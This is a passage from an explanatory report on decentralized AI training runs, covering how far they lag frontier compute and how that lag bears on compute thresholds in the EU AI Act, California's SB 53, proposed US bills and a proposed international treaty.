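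*Teutonic-I 10B*, from dendriteholdings, describes the unusual way the model was made. Each participant worked alone, taking the current best version of the model and trying to improve it with any data and method. A new version replaced the old one only if it was measurably better at predicting the next token in the same test passages. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded.

This removes the bandwidth problem, since participants only have to exchange finished versions. But no single improvement can use more computing power than one participant has, and nine out of ten attempts fail, which wastes most of the work behind them. The resulting model scored 75.3% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. Without figures for the participants' compute or a list of their datasets, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came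 from the competition and how much from better training data.

Teutonic's next model is larger, at about 110 billion parameters, but uses only about 7.3 billion of them for each token. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the model still had random weights in August 2026. It would need about 11 trillion training tokens just to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but received very little training. Macrocosmos, another company working on Bittensor, split the model among 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers. It stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it went well, reaching about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one place. But at its 9,000 tokens per second, matching the compute used to train Covenant-72B would take almost three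 years.

Cruz also argues that older chips make it cheaper to take part. Sixteen A100s, enough to hold one copy of the model, cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for the eight B200s that a Covenant-72B participant needed. But the eight B200s together have about 3.6 times the peak speed of the sixteen A100s, so at equal efficiency the A100s cost about 40% more for the same amount of computation.

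Some of the earlier leaders turned to other work. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a plan to use its network for several models at once after the Consilience 40B run, including further training of an existing 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Nous had good reason to change course, since Consilience 40B scores 24% on MMLU in the comparison by dendriteholdings, and guessing would give about 25%. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to its decentralized INTELLECT-2, centrally. Both choices make sense for a company that wants to build useful models, but neither produces a larger decentralized run.

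The shortage of hardware probably explains much of the missing growth. A network running at 1e17 FLOP/s would need almost four years to complete the 1.2e25 FLOP that the trend implied. Even at Templar's reported 9e17 FLOP/s, the run would take five months.

One donor has provided more. In September 2026 the nonprofit project Marin began training an open model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens, using computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives December 1 as the planned end of pretraining. The full run would take about 2.5e24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, without pooling computers over the internet.

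One year is a short period to judge by, and records tend to come in jumps. A single large run could still put decentralized training back on the trend, but in December 2027 that would take about 2.4e26 FLOP, 400 times the compute of the largest decentralized run so far. The Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, found in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remained concentrated.

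### The gap in December 2026

The decentralized record is still about 6e23 FLOP, so the current gap depends on how large frontier runs have become. If Grok 4's training run is still the largest, the gap remains about 830-fold. But little public data exists on the compute used for closed frontier models after early 2025, and larger runs may well have taken place. If the frontier grew fivefold during 2026, it is now at about 2.5e27 FLOP and the gap is about 4,000-fold.

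Many leading models need much less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a December 5, 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN cited a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including post-training. That is about 170 times the compute of the largest decentralized run. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

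## What the lag means for regulation based on computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers needed to build it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, summarize a report in which nineteen researchers made the case for it. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, lists three uses: seeing who develops advanced AI, steering computing power toward better purposes, and enforcing rules. The basic argument has four steps:

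1. The most capable models need very large amounts of training compute.
2. That compute comes from a few large sites.
3. Such sites are easy to find and have known owners.
4. Governments can therefore oversee the most capable models through those sites.

Governments can regulate AI through computing power in ways they can't through data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that the number of operations is a measurable proxy for a model's ability.

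### Where decentralized training weakens the argument

A capable model needs at least as much compute when its training is decentralized, and usually somewhat more, but that compute can be spread across many sites. If a thousand small owners can train a model together, inspectors have no large site to find and many more owners to deal with.

In the Epoch AI article, Sevilla concludes that decentralized projects limit which models regulation can reach, to the extent that governments enforce the rules through large data centers. Governments that monitor data centers could still oversee models too large for any decentralized network to train, but they might miss smaller ones. The largest decentralized run so far used about 6e23 FLOP, which is roughly the current minimum size for a model to fall within reach of this kind of enforcement.

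Sevilla's condition about data centers matters because a law can also apply to whoever organizes a training run or publishes the model. He expects the leading companies to keep training in data centers, since they can afford to build efficient ones. In his view, training over the internet lets more small developers train models well below the frontier but doesn't hide frontier training.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in March 2025 that fears about decentralized training were overstated. They argued that governments had few owners to monitor, because only around a dozen companies owned data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Their argument was mainly about multi-site training, but it also applies to frontier-scale training over the internet as long as those companies hold most of the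 chips.

The lag doesn't help governments regulate models a thousand times smaller than those at the frontier, but they were already unable to track many of those smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 1e23 FLOP by May 2025. Decentralized projects have added only a handful to that number.

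### Legal thresholds are fixed numbers

The 1,000-fold gap compares the training compute of decentralized runs with that of frontier models, which keeps growing. Laws mostly use a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which a duty or limit applies. A decentralized project can therefore cross a threshold without catching up with the frontier.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, according to the text as of July 27, 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Lighter duties start at a lower threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language generally counts as general-purpose above 1e23 FLOP, and its developer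 must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B is above that threshold and INTELLECT-1 is slightly below it.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Decentralized projects are far below that threshold. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six of the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

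The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also used a threshold of 1e26 operations in the version introduced in July. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's basic duties apply from the day a developer crosses that threshold, whatever its revenue. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill with the same threshold.

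*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress in December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and MONITOR would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A rule about release doesn't depend on where the model was trained.

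*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with the lowest limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval.

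Epoch AI's figures for size and growth give a rough date for each threshold, although the article doesn't make this calculation:

years = ln(threshold ÷ 6e23) ÷ ln(annual growth)

The table uses Epoch AI's rate of 20 times a year and, for comparison, the frontier's rate of 5 times a year.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Size relative to largest decentralized run | Years at 20 times a year | Years at 5 times a year |
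|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | Monitoring, proposed by Scher and colleagues | Already passed | – | – |
| 1e23 | General-purpose model, EU guidelines | Already passed | – | – |
| 1e24 | Ban, proposed by Scher and colleagues | 1.7 times | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1e25 | Systemic risk, EU AI Act | 17 times | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1e26 | SB 53; FRONTIER Act as introduced | 170 times | 1.7 | 3.2 |

In the last column, decentralized training stays about 830 times behind the frontier. Even so, it passes the EU threshold in under two years and California's in a little over three. A network that matched the peak speed of Folding@home could pass the EU threshold in a single 100-day run.

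If the record had grown 20-fold a year since Sevilla's article, it would have passed 1e24 around the beginning of March 2026 and reached 1e25 in early December. No known run has reached either size. If fast growth resumed now, each date would be about a year later.

### Thresholds that move

Governments can also change the thresholds. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it.

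Lawmakers mostly face pressure to raise compute thresholds, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If lawmakers raise thresholds in step with the frontier, the size of the lag matters again, because decentralized models that keep using hundreds of times less compute than frontier models would never reach the threshold.

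Whether it is acceptable to let a compute threshold rise depends on the threshold's purpose. A government can let it rise if it wants to watch the few most advanced developers, but has less reason to if it worries about a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly for this reason, and because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

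Under EU law, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, even if its training used less than 1e25 FLOP. A decentralized model could therefore face the stricter rules before it reached that threshold, provided that someone noticed what it could do.

### Duties fall on developers

These laws apply to people and organizations, so none of them depends on finding a data center. SB 53 covers a "person" who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act covers an "entity". The EU rules apply to the "provider", which develops a model or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even as a free download. When several organizations build a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI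 Models* (2025).

Today's decentralized projects fit these definitions well. Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI used other people's machines, but each company organized its own training run and put its name on the model. If one of them trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP for release in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if it owned none of the chips.

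The computing power used in decentralized training runs is easier to estimate than that used in frontier companies' runs. The EU guidelines call for compute estimates accurate to within 30%. Anyone can make a good estimate for Covenant-72B from its published size and number of training tokens, whereas Epoch AI had to infer Grok 4's compute from vague public statements.

Organizers of decentralized training runs would find some duties hard to carry out. Developers of systemic-risk models must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, but in a run that uses data parallelism, every participant has a full copy of the model on a machine that the organizer doesn't control. Theft matters less if the organizer plans to publish the model anyway, but before publication the organizer can't easily keep an unfinished or dangerous version private.

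The more general weakness is verification. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. A regulator can at least compare a report with evidence from a large data center, such as its power use, but has much less to go on when the machines are scattered. Decentralized training therefore mainly weakens regulation of developers who don't cooperate. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that regulations must be able to detect and prevent illicit distributed training, and recommends measures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

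Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on tracking chips. It would require any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so that run could have gone ahead only under supervision. The treaty would also restrict research that endangers its verification methods, which might well include work on training over slow connections.

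### A run that nobody controls

A fully peer-to-peer run would be harder to regulate because there would be no company to fine and nobody to order to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a network of this kind, in which the machines assign the work and merge the updates among themselves, so the run continues if any one machine fails.

Some people worry about decentralized networks running large models as well as training them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. But running a large model at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers, where governments can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that could also run the model might take away that option.

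No such network has trained a large model yet. Macrocosmos, for example, could stop the Orion-100B run. The split at Bittensor is a little more worrying because the network outlasted the company that had organized its largest run, though the successors were still a recognizable group.

Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any good idea from decentralized training and can afford hardware that others can't, such as chips with very fast memory. For the same reason, they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. Their greater concern is that capable models will spread more widely. A project can also start from a strong open model and post-train it, without paying for pretraining.

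Epoch AI takes no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad, and suggests judging it by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. That risk looks small now because anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, which took more compute than any decentralized run. It could grow if companies stopped publishing strong models, because decentralized projects might then become the main source of new ones. If those projects were still years behind the frontier, governments would at least have had time to see what models of that size can do and to prepare defenses.

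### Who gets to build advanced AI

Some critics think compute governance was a poor idea from the start. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doesn't think "AI" is a useful name for something to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software. In a conference abstract for the paper, he writes that current proposals are often infeasible, or would centralize power to an extraordinary degree and could backfire on their supporters.

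Mueller criticizes AI governance in general, and how well his criticism applies to compute governance depends on the size of the training run. Computers are everywhere, but few organizations have the roughly 20,000 H100s that a 1e26 FLOP run would occupy for 100 days, so overseeing such runs through chips seems feasible. His objection is much stronger at 1e22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin under the proposed treaty, because governments would have to supervise many ordinary projects. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk is lower than on the present course.

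Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees decentralized training as a way to spread power and calls it "a political technology" in *Import AI 439*. He estimates that about five companies can train a competitive frontier model, perhaps ten in coming years, and that no universities, governments or independent groups can. Pooling their computers would let these groups take part in large-scale training. He accepts that they may never match the frontier, but thinks the implications grow as they get closer.

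Sevilla also expects the public to benefit if decentralized projects keep publishing their model weights, because it could get larger open models than it would otherwise have. That hasn't happened so far, since centralized developers have released stronger open models. Distributing training across many machines doesn't guarantee shared control either, as Covenant AI's complaints about Bittensor show.

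A more distinctive advantage may be access to private data. Kryś and colleagues point out that people and companies hold far more data than they are willing to give an AI developer, including conversations, camera recordings and readings from cars. With suitable privacy methods, a decentralized run could train a model on this data while the data stays with its owners. Countries could also train a model together without sending their data abroad.

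Some of these benefits don't require thousands of anonymous participants. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers distributed training as a way for Europe to combine its small, fragmented supply of AI chips, since no single site there has enough power for a frontier run. Universities could share their clusters in the same way, and governments would know who was responsible for each site.
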